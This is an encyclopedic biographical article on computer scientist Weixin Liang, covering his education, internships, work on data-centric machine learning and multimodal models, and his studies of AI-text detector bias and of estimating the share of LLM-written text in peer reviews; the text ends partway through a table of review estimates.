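# Weixin Liang: career and research, from data-centric machine learning to measuring LLM use in writing

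## Who is Weixin Liang, and where has he studied and worked?

Weixin Liang is a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where he works on image generation. He earned his PhD at Stanford University under James Zou. He is known mostly for research on large language models (LLMs), especially how people's writing changed after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, he and four colleagues showed that AI-text detectors often misclassified work by non-native English writers as AI-generated. He then led studies estimating how much text LLMs had written or substantially changed in scientific papers, peer reviews, job postings, press releases and consumer complaints.

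He has also written a second, larger group of papers. Many of these are on data-centric machine learning, which improves or explains models by studying their training and test data rather than changing their design. The rest cover topics including computer hardware, chatbots, and models that handle text, images and speech together. Some of his papers have two dates because they first came out as preprints, which are posted publicly before or without peer review. For example, his paper on Mixture-of-Transformers, a design that needs less computation for models that mix text and images, was a preprint in November 2024 and a journal article in 2025.

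### Zhejiang University and the hardware papers

Liang has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Zhejiang University in China (2019), a master's in electrical engineering from Stanford (2021) and a PhD in computer science from Stanford (2025). The years come from *Weixin Liang*, a profile on the recruiting site Stackforce that looks like a copy of one he wrote while job-hunting. His dissertation confirms the year of the PhD.

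Liang's early research was on computer security and image recognition, not language. As an undergraduate, he and four co-authors proposed MemCloak (2018), a lightweight way to hide which parts of memory a program accesses and when. Encryption alone does not hide this pattern, and an attacker who observes it can work out what kind of program is running and sometimes its secret keys. On his homepage, Liang lists an outstanding graduation thesis award from Zhejiang beside this paper. Another early project, CU-Net (2019), identified textile fibres from images, which avoids the damage that older tests can do to the sample.

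Liang spent the summer of 2018 at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which led to DeepStore (2019). When a neural network searches a large collection of images or recordings, much of the time goes to moving data from the storage drive to the processor. DeepStore puts small neural-network accelerators inside the drive. According to Stackforce, queries ran up to 17.7 times faster than on a conventional graphics processor and drive, with up to 78.6 times better energy efficiency. Liang, then a student, was third of ten authors.

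Liang used his hardware training again in 2025, when he and three colleagues built an LLM agent that learns to write fast code for new AI chips. Their paper on it won a best paper award at a workshop of ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. On his homepage he also mentions more recent projects that use AI agents to automate parts of chip design.

### Stanford: from chatbots to a dissertation on writing

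Stackforce lists Liang as a research assistant in Stanford's computer science department from September 2019, two years before the start date it gives for his doctorate. His early papers from this period are about dialogue systems, or chatbots. He wrote four of them with Zhou Yu, a specialist in the field.

The first was MOSS (2020), which dealt with dialogue systems that carry out tasks. Such a system has to work out what the user means, keep track of the conversation, decide what to do next and phrase a reply. Liang, Yu and two colleagues trained all four steps together, while letting developers supply correct answers for whichever intermediate steps they had them.

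Liang, Zou and Yu next studied how developers score such systems, which was usually by asking users to rate the conversation they had just had. They found these ratings skewed, noisy and insensitive, because users applied the scale differently. They cleaned the ratings in three stages and used the result to build an automatic evaluator that compares dialogues. In ALICE (2020), the same three taught a model through short explanations of how two concepts differ (Liang's example is COVID and flu), and found this much more efficient than giving it labelled examples. HERALD (2021), written with Kaihui Liang and Yu, automated most of the labelling needed to train a model to predict whether a user is engaged.

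Three of these four papers are about how bad labels can be and how to make them with less human effort. That is already data-centric work, though Liang presents it as his conversational-AI period.

Almost none of this work went into his PhD dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025). The dissertation combines five studies: one on the bias of AI-text detectors, three that estimate how much LLM text is in peer reviews, scientific papers and public documents, and one on whether an LLM can give researchers useful comments on a manuscript. It has no chapter on dialogue, datasets or models that combine text and images, although by Stackforce's dates he had spent half of 2024 working on such models at Meta.

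Zou signed the dissertation as principal adviser. Anshul Kundaje, who works on computational genomics, and Dan Jurafsky, a linguist and computer scientist, also signed it. In the acknowledgements, Liang thanks all three as committee members, along with the sociologist Daniel McFarland and the computer scientist Tatsunori Hashimoto. He also thanks McFarland's research group, the Mimir Knowledge Creation Lab, and a workshop in computational sociology. These ties to sociology are unusual for a computer science student, but they suit a thesis that is as much about how institutions adopt a technology as about the technology itself.

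Liang's homepage gives a different list, in which he mentions "working closely with" seven professors: Christopher Manning, Christopher Potts, Jurafsky, McFarland, Zou, Li Fei-Fei and Serena Yeung. Only Zou was his principal adviser. Manning, Potts, Li and Yeung were not among the signatories or on the committee, but each has written with him. Manning and Potts co-wrote the study of scientific papers, Li a 2022 article on creating data for trustworthy AI, and Yeung a 2022 paper on how models represent images and text. Kundaje and Hashimoto, who served on the committee, are not on the homepage list.

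Sources differ on when Liang's PhD ended. His dissertation's title page is dated June 2025, and he posted the text as a preprint on 20 June, but his Stackforce profile gives March 2025. Both could be right if he finished his research some months before he filed. June is the better date to use because the title page is part of the document his committee signed, while the profile is a copy of a CV.

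### Internships and visits

Between 2018 and 2024 Liang spent time at a second university and five companies.

| Dates | Where, and as what | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, summer intern | Neural-network accelerators inside storage drives |
| April to June 2019 | Apple, Shanghai, software engineer intern | Conversational AI |
| July to September 2019 | Tencent, Beijing, machine learning engineer intern | Language processing and models that combine several kinds of data |
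| June to September 2020 | Amazon, Sunnyvale, applied scientist intern | Answering questions about images |
| June to December 2022 | Hugging Face, Palo Alto, visiting researcher | How developers document their AI models |
| June to December 2024 | Meta FAIR, Menlo Park, research scientist intern | Cheaper training of models for text, images and speech |

All the dates come from Stackforce and may be unreliable. The Illinois entry, for example, dates a summer internship to "January 2018", so only the year is usable. Four of the six stays each led to at least one paper. For the other two, at Apple and Tencent, the profile gives only a few keywords, and Liang's list of publications includes nothing that he ties to either company.

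At Amazon, he worked with the research team for the Alexa voice assistant on LRTA ("Look, Read, Think, Answer"), a system that answers questions about pictures. Most such systems produce an answer in one step, without showing how they reached it. In LRTA, one part analyses the scene, another turns the question into a series of operations, and a third carries them out, with a readable explanation at each step. Liang and his colleagues also tested how well the system held up when they changed the wording of questions. They presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2020. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "modular supervision", which also appears in the full title of MOSS, and the idea is much the same in both. The system is trained as a whole, but its individual parts are also checked.

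Liang's stay at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download, led to a study of the documentation of some 32,000 models, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. His visit to FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, led to the Mixture-of-Transformers design. Liang writes on his homepage that he and his co-authors introduced it "at Meta", which matches the profile.

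### The people he works with

Liang's most important collaborator is James Zou, an associate professor of biomedical data science at Stanford with courtesy appointments in computer science and electrical engineering, according to a short biography, Amgen's *James Zou*. Zou's group mostly builds AI for medicine, including a system for assessing heart function that US regulators have cleared, but it also made Gradio, a tool that more than a million developers use. Zou co-authored 21 of the 33 papers on Liang's homepage, including every one from 2022 to 2024. The two were writing together by 2020, before the listed start of Liang's PhD. Zou is on only three of the ten papers from 2025, and the others come from the Meta group and from newer collaborations at Stanford and elsewhere.

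McFarland contributed expertise in sociology. He, Liang, Zou and Scott Elrod first published together in 2022, on 4,512 inventions that Stanford's technology licensing office had marketed between 1970 and 2020. They looked for factors associated with commercial success, such as the make-up of the team of inventors. They also found that descriptions of high-earning and low-earning inventions in the same field used different language. Liang later estimated LLM use in a similar way, by looking for a statistical signal in the wording of a large collection of documents. McFarland co-authored the peer-review study that introduced this method and the study of LLM comments on manuscripts.

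Yaohui Zhang is Liang's most regular collaborator on the measurement work. He and Liang are marked as equal contributors on the peer-review study and the study of public documents, and he is second author of the study of scientific papers. A fourth paper, from 2025, is about whether LLMs would review papers better by comparing them in pairs. Zhang is its first author and Liang its last, a position that usually goes to the supervisor. (Yuhui Zhang, who worked with Liang on manuscript feedback and on models of images and text, is a different person.) Hancheng Cao is a coauthor of all four papers and of the manuscript-feedback study.

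Mert Yuksekgonul, a machine-learning researcher, has one paper on the list, the famous 2023 study of AI-text detectors. He, Liang, Yining Mao and Eric Wu are marked as equal contributors, and Zou is the fifth author.

Most of the honours Liang lists are for this group's work on writing. He was runner-up for best presentation at the 2024 International Conference on the Science of Science and Innovation, held at the US National Academy of Sciences, and he credits that prize to both the peer-review study and the study of scientific papers. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, selected the peer-review study for an oral presentation, an honour given to the top 5% of accepted papers. The journal *Patterns* included the study of public documents in its editors' picks for 2025. He lists no fellowship or career award. He also reviews for *Science*, and says more than 300 media outlets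 have covered his research.

### OpenAI

On his homepage, Liang lists his position as member of technical staff in research. He says he is a core member of the image-generation group and contributed to ChatGPT Images 2.0, an upgrade of ChatGPT's image generator that OpenAI launched on 21 April 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0*, 2026). It makes images up to 2,000 pixels wide and up to three times as wide as they are tall, or the reverse, which is useful for infographics (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0, Codex Labs developer training service*, 2026).

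Weixin Liang is not credited on the previous version, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The Japanese edition of the announcement, *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025), lists well over a hundred contributors, from the research lead to the lawyers and a long list of special thanks. The Liang on the core team is Bing Liang, another researcher.

The evidence for his role in the later version is mostly his own word. gpt-image2cn.pages.dev's *GPT Image 2 Team Revealed* (2026) lists him on a core team of 13 and says he joined OpenAI straight after his PhD in 2025. But it is a promotional blog post made with the help of AI tools, and its account of his research at Meta repeats phrases from his homepage, so it is hardly independent evidence. His start date is even less certain. A start in the second half of 2025 would fit both the dissertation and the missing December credit, if he joined the image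 team late or was busy with the next model, but nothing firmer than the blog supports it.

The role is plausible, because at Meta he had worked on training single models to handle both text and images, and building an image generator into a chatbot takes much the same skills. His best-known studies, on AI-written text, are far less relevant to the job.

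## What did Liang contribute to machine learning itself?

Most of Liang's machine-learning papers fall into two groups. The first covers how data misleads models, how to improve it, and how well developers describe it. The second covers multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images.

### Better data instead of better models

In 2022 Liang, Zou and five colleagues published an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on creating data for trustworthy AI. It sets out best practices and open problems for four stages: deciding what data to collect, cleaning it, annotating it, and using it to evaluate a model. Liang writes that as software automates more of model-building, these stages take up much of the time and money. Zou told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that making good datasets had been "an artisanal process" and that he wanted to turn it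 into a more principled science.

Liang and his colleagues favour reporting a model's results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide serious errors in one group. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) cites two of Liang's papers for this idea, the 2022 article and the paper on MetaShift, a collection of image sets for testing models in different contexts.

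MetaShift deals with distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Suppose a model learns what cats look like from indoor photos. It may then fail on an outdoor cat, because it has learned to rely on sofas and sinks as clues. Earlier benchmarks usually had only a handful of such shifts and did not record what had changed. Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, built theirs from 113,018 photos that already had labels for the objects in them. For each class, such as cats, they made a set for every context with enough photos, such as "cat with sink" or "cat with fence". They then measured how much any two sets, X and Y, had in common:

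$$\text{overlap}(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

Liang and Zou's MetaShift is a collection of 12,868 sets of photos in 410 classes, with about 200 photos in each set. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of shared photos divided by the size of the smaller set. "Cat with sink" and "cat with faucet" share many photos, so they are close together. Liang and Zou linked overlapping sets in a graph and used its shape to calculate a distance between any two sets, which shows how large the shift is between them.

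In one experiment, they trained models to tell cats from dogs, then tested them on 129 photos of dogs with shelves. The training cats were always on sofas or beds, and only the contexts of the training dogs changed. With ordinary training, accuracy was 84.4% when those contexts were closest to the test photos and 24.0% when they were furthest away, which means the model mistook most of the dogs for cats. Random guessing would get 50%. Four training methods designed to cope with such shifts between training and test photos did little better, and the best reached only 34.1% at the greatest distance. Across the four tasks they tried, ordinary training did best on moderate shifts, and no method was consistently best on large ones.

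### Skin tone and skin disease

Distribution shift matters more when a model is used to detect cancer. Liang was one of three equal first contributors to Diverse Dermatology Images, a collection of photos of skin lesions from Stanford clinics, all with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021) used an early version with 440 images to test three AI systems that classify lesions as benign or malignant. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 1 means the system ranks every malignant lesion above every benign one and 0.5 is no better than chance.

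| System | Its original test | New images | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

At its usual threshold, DeepDerm detected 69% of the cancers on light skin but only 23% on dark skin. The team retrained it with three of the methods Liang and Zou tried on MetaShift, but the gap remained.

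The full collection, published in August 2022, has 656 images. The models again did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases, and so did dermatologists, who often label the data such models learn from. But fine-tuning the models on the new images closed the gap between light and dark skin, according to *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022). This is probably the best evidence in Liang's work for the data-centric approach, because more varied data succeeded where cleverer training had failed. The overall drop in performance is harder to interpret, because doctors seldom biopsy obviously harmless lesions and the collection therefore contains an unusual number of difficult cases.

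It is also unclear how much of the problem is due to skin tone. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, all three systems improved, and ModelDerm's skin-tone gap disappeared. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of skin tone and disease mix using the 656 images and a second collection. A model trained on skin cancers fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across categories) when tested on mostly non-cancerous conditions. The gaps between skin tones were 0.10 to 0.18, and the group with the worst results varied by model. However, each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, too few to settle the matter. A meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found an average skin-tone gap of 0.07 on the ROC measure. Both factors seem to matter,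 and the mix of diseases may matter more.

### What people write about inventions, models and datasets

Liang was also analysing documents before he turned to AI-written text. In a 2022 study of Stanford inventions, he and his colleagues compared the descriptions of high-earning and low-earning inventions within each field, since otherwise the words might only have shown which fields earn more. The study doesn't show whether better wording helps sell an invention, because the licensing office may write differently about inventions it already expects to do well.

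He next used text analysis to study how AI developers document their models. A model card is a short document in which developers explain how they trained and tested a model, what it is for and where it fails. In October 2022, about 43% of the models on Hugging Face had one (32,111 of 74,970), but those models made up 90.5% of downloads. Liang, Rajani and colleagues searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in, then used topic modelling, which groups sentences by theme, to see what they had written.

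| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers left out the environmental impact section most often, and automated tools generated about 85% of the ones included. The figures measure only whether a section exists, so the share of model cards that usefully describe a model's limitations is probably even lower.

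The team also tested whether better model cards attract users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the team compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. In the first batch, of 26 models, weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second batch, of 16, they rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but it is hard to say from such small and conflicting results that the cards made a difference.

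Datasets have similar cards. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) found 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, of which only 7,433 had a card with anything in it. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had all five sections that the site recommends, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up just 2.1% of the cards' text.

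*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a later check of 100 model cards, suggests that developers still prefer to document technical details. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but over 80% left out interpretability, or how to understand the model's decisions. The sample was small and deliberately varied, so the high figure for evaluation doesn't prove that practice has improved since 2022.

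### Why images and text sit apart

Liang's best-known theoretical result is about models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. CLIP has one neural network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that all the images sit in one region of this space and all the text in another, even though a photo of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" should end up close together. They called this the modality gap, and also found it in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

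The gap is there before training begins. A network with random weights squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, so that they all point in nearly the same direction. The authors measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In one untrained image network, the average was 0.99. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a random layer will very probably make two inputs more similar:

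$$\cos(\phi(Wu+b),\phi(Wv+b))>\cos(u,v)$$

Here *u* and *v* are the inputs, *W* and *b* are the layer's random weights, and *φ* replaces negative numbers with zero. Each extra layer therefore tends to narrow the cone. The cone's direction depends on the random starting weights, so CLIP's two networks start with separate cones. This happens even when both networks receive identical data, so the gap doesn't depend on differences between pictures and words.

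Training could close the gap, but CLIP's contrastive training preserves it. For a batch of *N* image-caption pairs, the image half of the training loss, which the model tries to make as small as possible, is:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The top of the fraction measures how close image *xᵢ* is to its own caption *yᵢ*, and the bottom adds up its closeness to every caption in the batch. The temperature, *τ*, sets how heavily the loss penalizes near misses. CLIP's temperature is 1/100 after training, which multiplies every similarity by 100, so the loss is large even when a wrong caption is only slightly closer than the right one.

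The gap between image and text embeddings in CLIP was 0.82, in a space where every embedding is a distance of 1 from the centre. Shifting the two groups closer together raised the loss, but this effect faded at higher temperatures. In a small simulation, the effect appeared only when some images were closer to the wrong captions, which suggests that these mismatches help keep the two groups apart.

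They then trained two new models. One started with the usual gap of 1.19 and ended at 1.30, while the other started with almost none (0.04) and ended at 0.75. Training can therefore create a large gap by itself, which makes the starting cones look less important. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap still appeared after training in an idealised experiment that removed the proposed causes, and suggests calling it a "contrastive gap". According to a survey of explanations in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), other researchers attribute the gap to insufficient training, or to images and captions that carry different information. Later work has thus supported the 2022 paper's description of the gap more than its explanation.

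When Liang and colleagues changed the gap without retraining CLIP, the effects were modest. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 56.5% on satellite images and by less than one percentage point on four other tasks. The best gap was larger than the original for some tasks and smaller for others. Widening it to 0.97 also made CLIP less likely to give photos of people offensive labels, such as "criminal" or the name of an animal. The rate fell for all seven racial groups tested, from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces and from 1.1% to 1.0% for Black faces. Liang and colleagues did not recommend closing the gap, and later attempts to narrow it after training have sometimes made models worse.

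### Mixture-of-Transformers

During his internship at Meta, Liang worked on models that generate both text and images. He and his colleagues found that such models also represent different kinds of data separately, even when the design treats them all alike, so they gave each kind its own weights. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this throughout the transformer, the standard design for large language models.

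Suppose a model receives a caption containing the word "cat", followed by a picture. It processes both as one sequence of tokens, which are pieces of the text or image. An ordinary "dense" transformer uses the same weights for every token. Mixture-of-Transformers uses text weights for the "cat" token and image weights for the image tokens. For each token, the weights produce a query (used to find relevant tokens), a key (matched against queries) and a value (the information the token can pass on).

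The model then puts all the tokens back in their original order and applies attention across the whole sequence:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *dₖ* is the number of entries in each key. The formula compares queries with keys to determine how much of each value a token receives. This lets the image token use information from "cat". Separate weights then process the two tokens for the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network, which does much of the processing. The next layer repeats these steps.

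Each token uses only one set of weights, so a training step needs the same amount of computation as in a dense model, though the full model takes more memory. The new design saves computation by learning in fewer steps. This table shows how much computation it needed to match a dense model when each token used about 7 billion parameters.

| Training setting | Share of the dense model's computation |
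|---|---|
| Text and images, both learned by predicting the next token | 55.8% |
| The same, with speech added | 37.2% for speech, 55.8% for text and images |
| Text learned by predicting the next token, images by removing noise | About a third for images, little or no saving for text |

The model saved less actual time on text than on images. On Nvidia A100 chips, it matched the dense model's image quality in 47.2% of the time and its text quality in 75.6%.

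In a smaller model, most of the benefit came from separating the feed-forward networks. Separating the attention weights as well saved about another third of the computation for images and 10% for text. Liang and his coauthors also compared their design with a mixture of experts, in which the model learns where to send each token instead of following a fixed rule. The mixture of experts' advantage over the dense model on images disappeared at 7 billion parameters. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair. The mixture of experts could use later tokens during testing, which may have helped it, but unfamiliar test data may have hurt it.

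Liang has since worked on two extensions. Mixture-of-Mamba (2025) uses separate weights in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that processes sequences without standard attention. When it learned images by removing noise, it matched a dense model while using 34.76% of the computation, but the largest version had only 1.4 billion parameters. LMFusion (2025) adds image abilities to Llama 3, an existing text model, while preserving its language skills, so developers don't have to start from scratch.

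Liang says on his homepage that Mixture-of-Transformers has inspired "extensive follow-on work" by other researchers. These two extensions are weak evidence of that, because he and Lili Yu, a co-author of the original paper, worked on both.

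## Why did Liang turn to AI-written text, and how is it measured?

ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. Liang and his colleagues tested AI-text detectors in March 2023 and published the results that year. He also kept working on his older subjects. His homepage lists papers on model and dataset documentation in 2024 and on multimodal models in 2025. His multimodal work at Meta began months after his first study of AI text in peer reviews came out.

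Liang gives research reasons for turning to AI-written text, but no personal ones. In his dissertation, he writes that institutions were adopting AI-text detectors that might be unfair, and that nobody had a systematic way to measure how much people used LLMs. His earlier research may also have led him to the topic, though this is inference. He had already studied medical AI that worked worse for one group of people, and had compared the wording of large collections of documents. He also says that his chatbot research taught him how language technology moves from the laboratory into products.

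### The detector study

An AI-text detector labels a document as written by a person or by an LLM. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it wrongly labels as AI-written. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) measured this rate for seven popular detectors, including GPTZero and Originality.AI. They used 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum that were written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. All the essays were written before ChatGPT was released.

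On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. A teacher who tried several detectors on a similar student essay would therefore probably find one that flagged it as AI-written.

Liang and his colleagues suspected that the cause was perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens, where *pₖ* is the probability that the model gave to token number *k*, the formula is:

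$$\text{perplexity}=\left(p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Plain, predictable wording has low perplexity. LLMs tend to choose likely words, so their text scores low, and many detectors treat a low score as a sign of AI. People writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and use simpler sentences, which could lower their scores too. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

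To test the idea, the team had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's and simplify those in the American essays.

| Essays | Change to vocabulary | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | Richer | 61.22% | 11.77% |
| American eighth-grade | Simpler | 5.19% | 56.65% |

Perplexity rose in the first experiment and fell in the second, and the detectors' classifications changed as the theory predicts. The first result is more convincing because ChatGPT's edits to the TOEFL essays should have led the detectors to flag more of them, yet the detectors flagged far fewer. In the second experiment, ChatGPT had also edited the essays, so the detectors may have flagged some of them because they did contain AI-written text. Neither experiment isolates perplexity completely, because changing a text's vocabulary also alters other features.

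The team also compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by the ICLR 2023 conference, which had closed to submissions two months before ChatGPT came out. Abstracts by researchers based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review scores. The evidence was fairly weak, however (p = 0.033), and a researcher's country is only a rough guide to their first language.

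The detectors also often missed AI-generated text once an LLM had reworded it. Liang and his colleagues strongly advised against using detectors to judge students' work, especially that of non-native speakers.

A gap of 56 percentage points is too large to explain by chance, even with only 179 essays. Its cause is less certain, because the two groups differed in much more than their first language. One group was taking an English exam, while the other was made up of American children aged about 13 or 14 who were writing for a different purpose. Age, topic and exam preparation could all have affected the wording. The authors called the study a pilot and warned that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so newer detectors might behave differently.

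### Do newer detectors have the same bias?

Some do, but the results vary widely between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided the problem of unmatched groups by running 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English writers and on versions of the same manuscripts that native speakers had professionally edited. This table shows false positive rates for some of the detectors on documents from 2018 to 2022, which Park, Jeong and Kim treat as free of AI text.

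| Detector | Original manuscripts | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing lowered MAGE's rate but raised Fast-DetectGPT's, which suggests that not every detector penalises non-native phrasing. Detectors clearly respond to style, but not all in the same way. The study has no comparison group of native writers, so it can't show whether any detector treats them better. A rate of 100% also suggests that a detector is unsuited to academic prose. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

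The effect also depends on the language. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found that essays by non-native writers of Czech were more surprising to a language model than essays by native schoolchildren. A small vocabulary makes text more predictable, but grammatical mistakes make it less so, and Czech has many word endings that writers can get wrong. The three types of detector they tested showed no systematic bias against non-native writers and worked well without relying on perplexity. The simplest wrongly flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones, but the difference was not significant.

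Al Ali and his colleagues also remeasured the English essays from Liang's study with a newer language model, Llama 3.2. The average entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was 2.5 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones. The gap Liang found therefore did not depend on GPT-2, though it does not apply to second-language writing in general.

Text length may matter too. Turnitin, which has a commercial interest because it sells detection software to schools and universities, responded to the 2023 study with its own figures. It reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

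Newer commercial detectors learn from examples. *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) describes how one of them, Pangram, works. Its developers take text that people wrote before LLMs were common and have an LLM write an imitation of each passage. They train a neural network to tell the two apart, add the human passages that it gets wrong to the training data, and train it again. They also set a high threshold for labeling text as AI-written. Goldsmith-Pinkham cites a 2025 evaluation by Jabarian and Imas in which Pangram was one of the few detectors with a low false positive rate on articles from before 2020. Pangram gave Goldsmith-Pinkham $5,000 in credits for his own analysis.

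A detector that almost never flags human writing can't have a gap near 56 points, unless the test left out the writers whose work it wrongly flags. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to the best current detectors, but they are still a good reason to ask for a detector's error rate on the kinds of writing and writers it will be used on.

### Estimating a share without judging anyone

Liang then developed a way to estimate how much LLM text a whole collection contains. He says in his dissertation that he did this because judgments about individual documents are unreliable and possibly biased. The estimate, called alpha (α), is the fraction of sentences in the collection that an LLM wrote or substantially changed.

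The method compares the collection with two sets of reference texts, one written by people and one by an LLM. For the study of peer reviews, the human set was about 40,000 reviews from the ICLR conferences of 2018 to 2022, all written before ChatGPT. For the LLM set, the researchers gave an LLM papers and the conference's reviewer instructions and had it write reviews.

They then counted the share of sentences in each set that contained a given adjective. They chose adjectives because they gave steadier results than nouns, verbs or adverbs, and left out technical terms. Some adjectives are much more common in LLM reviews, and their use rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. At ICLR 2024, a sentence was 34.7 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and 11.2 times as likely to contain "intricate".

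A single made-up word is enough to show how this leads to an estimate. Suppose it appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of LLM sentences and 2% of the sentences in the collection being studied. The right value of α is the one that produces the 2%:

$$(1-\alpha)\times 1\%+\alpha\times 11\%=2\%$$

The answer is α = 10%. In a collection of 1,000 sentences, people would have written 900 and used the word in 9 of them, while an LLM would have written 100 and used it in 11. The word would therefore appear in 20 sentences, or 2%. An LLM would have written just over half of those 20, so the word gives a useful estimate for the collection but almost no basis for accusing the writer of any one sentence.

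The real method uses many adjectives at once. It first calculates how likely each sentence *x* would be if a person had written it:

$$P(x)=\prod_{t\in x}p(t)\times\prod_{t\notin x}(1-p(t))$$

Here *p(t)* is the share of human sentences that contain the adjective *t*. The formula multiplies *p(t)* for every adjective in the sentence by 1 − *p(t)* for every adjective not in it. *Q(x)* is the same calculation with the shares from LLM text. Both assume that adjectives occur independently, which is not quite true of real writing but makes the calculation manageable.

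If a fraction α of the sentences comes from an LLM, the collection follows the mixture (1 − α)*P* + α*Q*. The method chooses the α that makes the *n* observed sentences most likely, by finding the highest value of:

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big((1-\alpha)P(x_i)+\alpha Q(x_i)\big)$$

To check the method, Liang and his colleagues mixed human reviews written before ChatGPT with LLM reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25% LLM text.

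| True share of LLM text | Estimate, ICLR 2023 | Estimate, NeurIPS 2022 | Estimate, CoRL 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

The error never exceeded 2.4 percentage points, even for NeurIPS and CoRL, two conferences whose reviews were not in the reference set. The best method that classified sentences one by one was off by up to 11.2 points on unfamiliar data. Three published detectors gave almost the same answer whatever the true share was. Counting words also takes less than a ten-millionth of the computing power.

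These tests can't rule out every error. The method assumes that people's own vocabulary stays roughly the same, so if reviewers started using "intricate" more often on their own, α would rise without any LLM use. It also works best when the reference LLM is similar to the ones people used. The bias Liang found in detectors is less of a worry here because the estimates were accurate even though many of the human reviews in the tests were by non-native speakers. A big change in who writes reviews could still affect the estimates.

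### Peer reviews after ChatGPT

Liang, Yaohui Zhang, Daniel McFarland and their colleagues first used the method in 2024, on reviews from four AI conferences and 15 Nature portfolio journals. They used separate reference texts for the journals.

| Venue | Last estimate before ChatGPT | First estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% (2023) | 10.6% (2024) |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% (2022) | 9.1% (2023) |
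| CoRL | 2.4% (2022) | 6.5% (2023) |
| EMNLP | No data | 16.9% (2023) |
| Nature portfolio | 1.0% (2022) | 1.6% (2023) |

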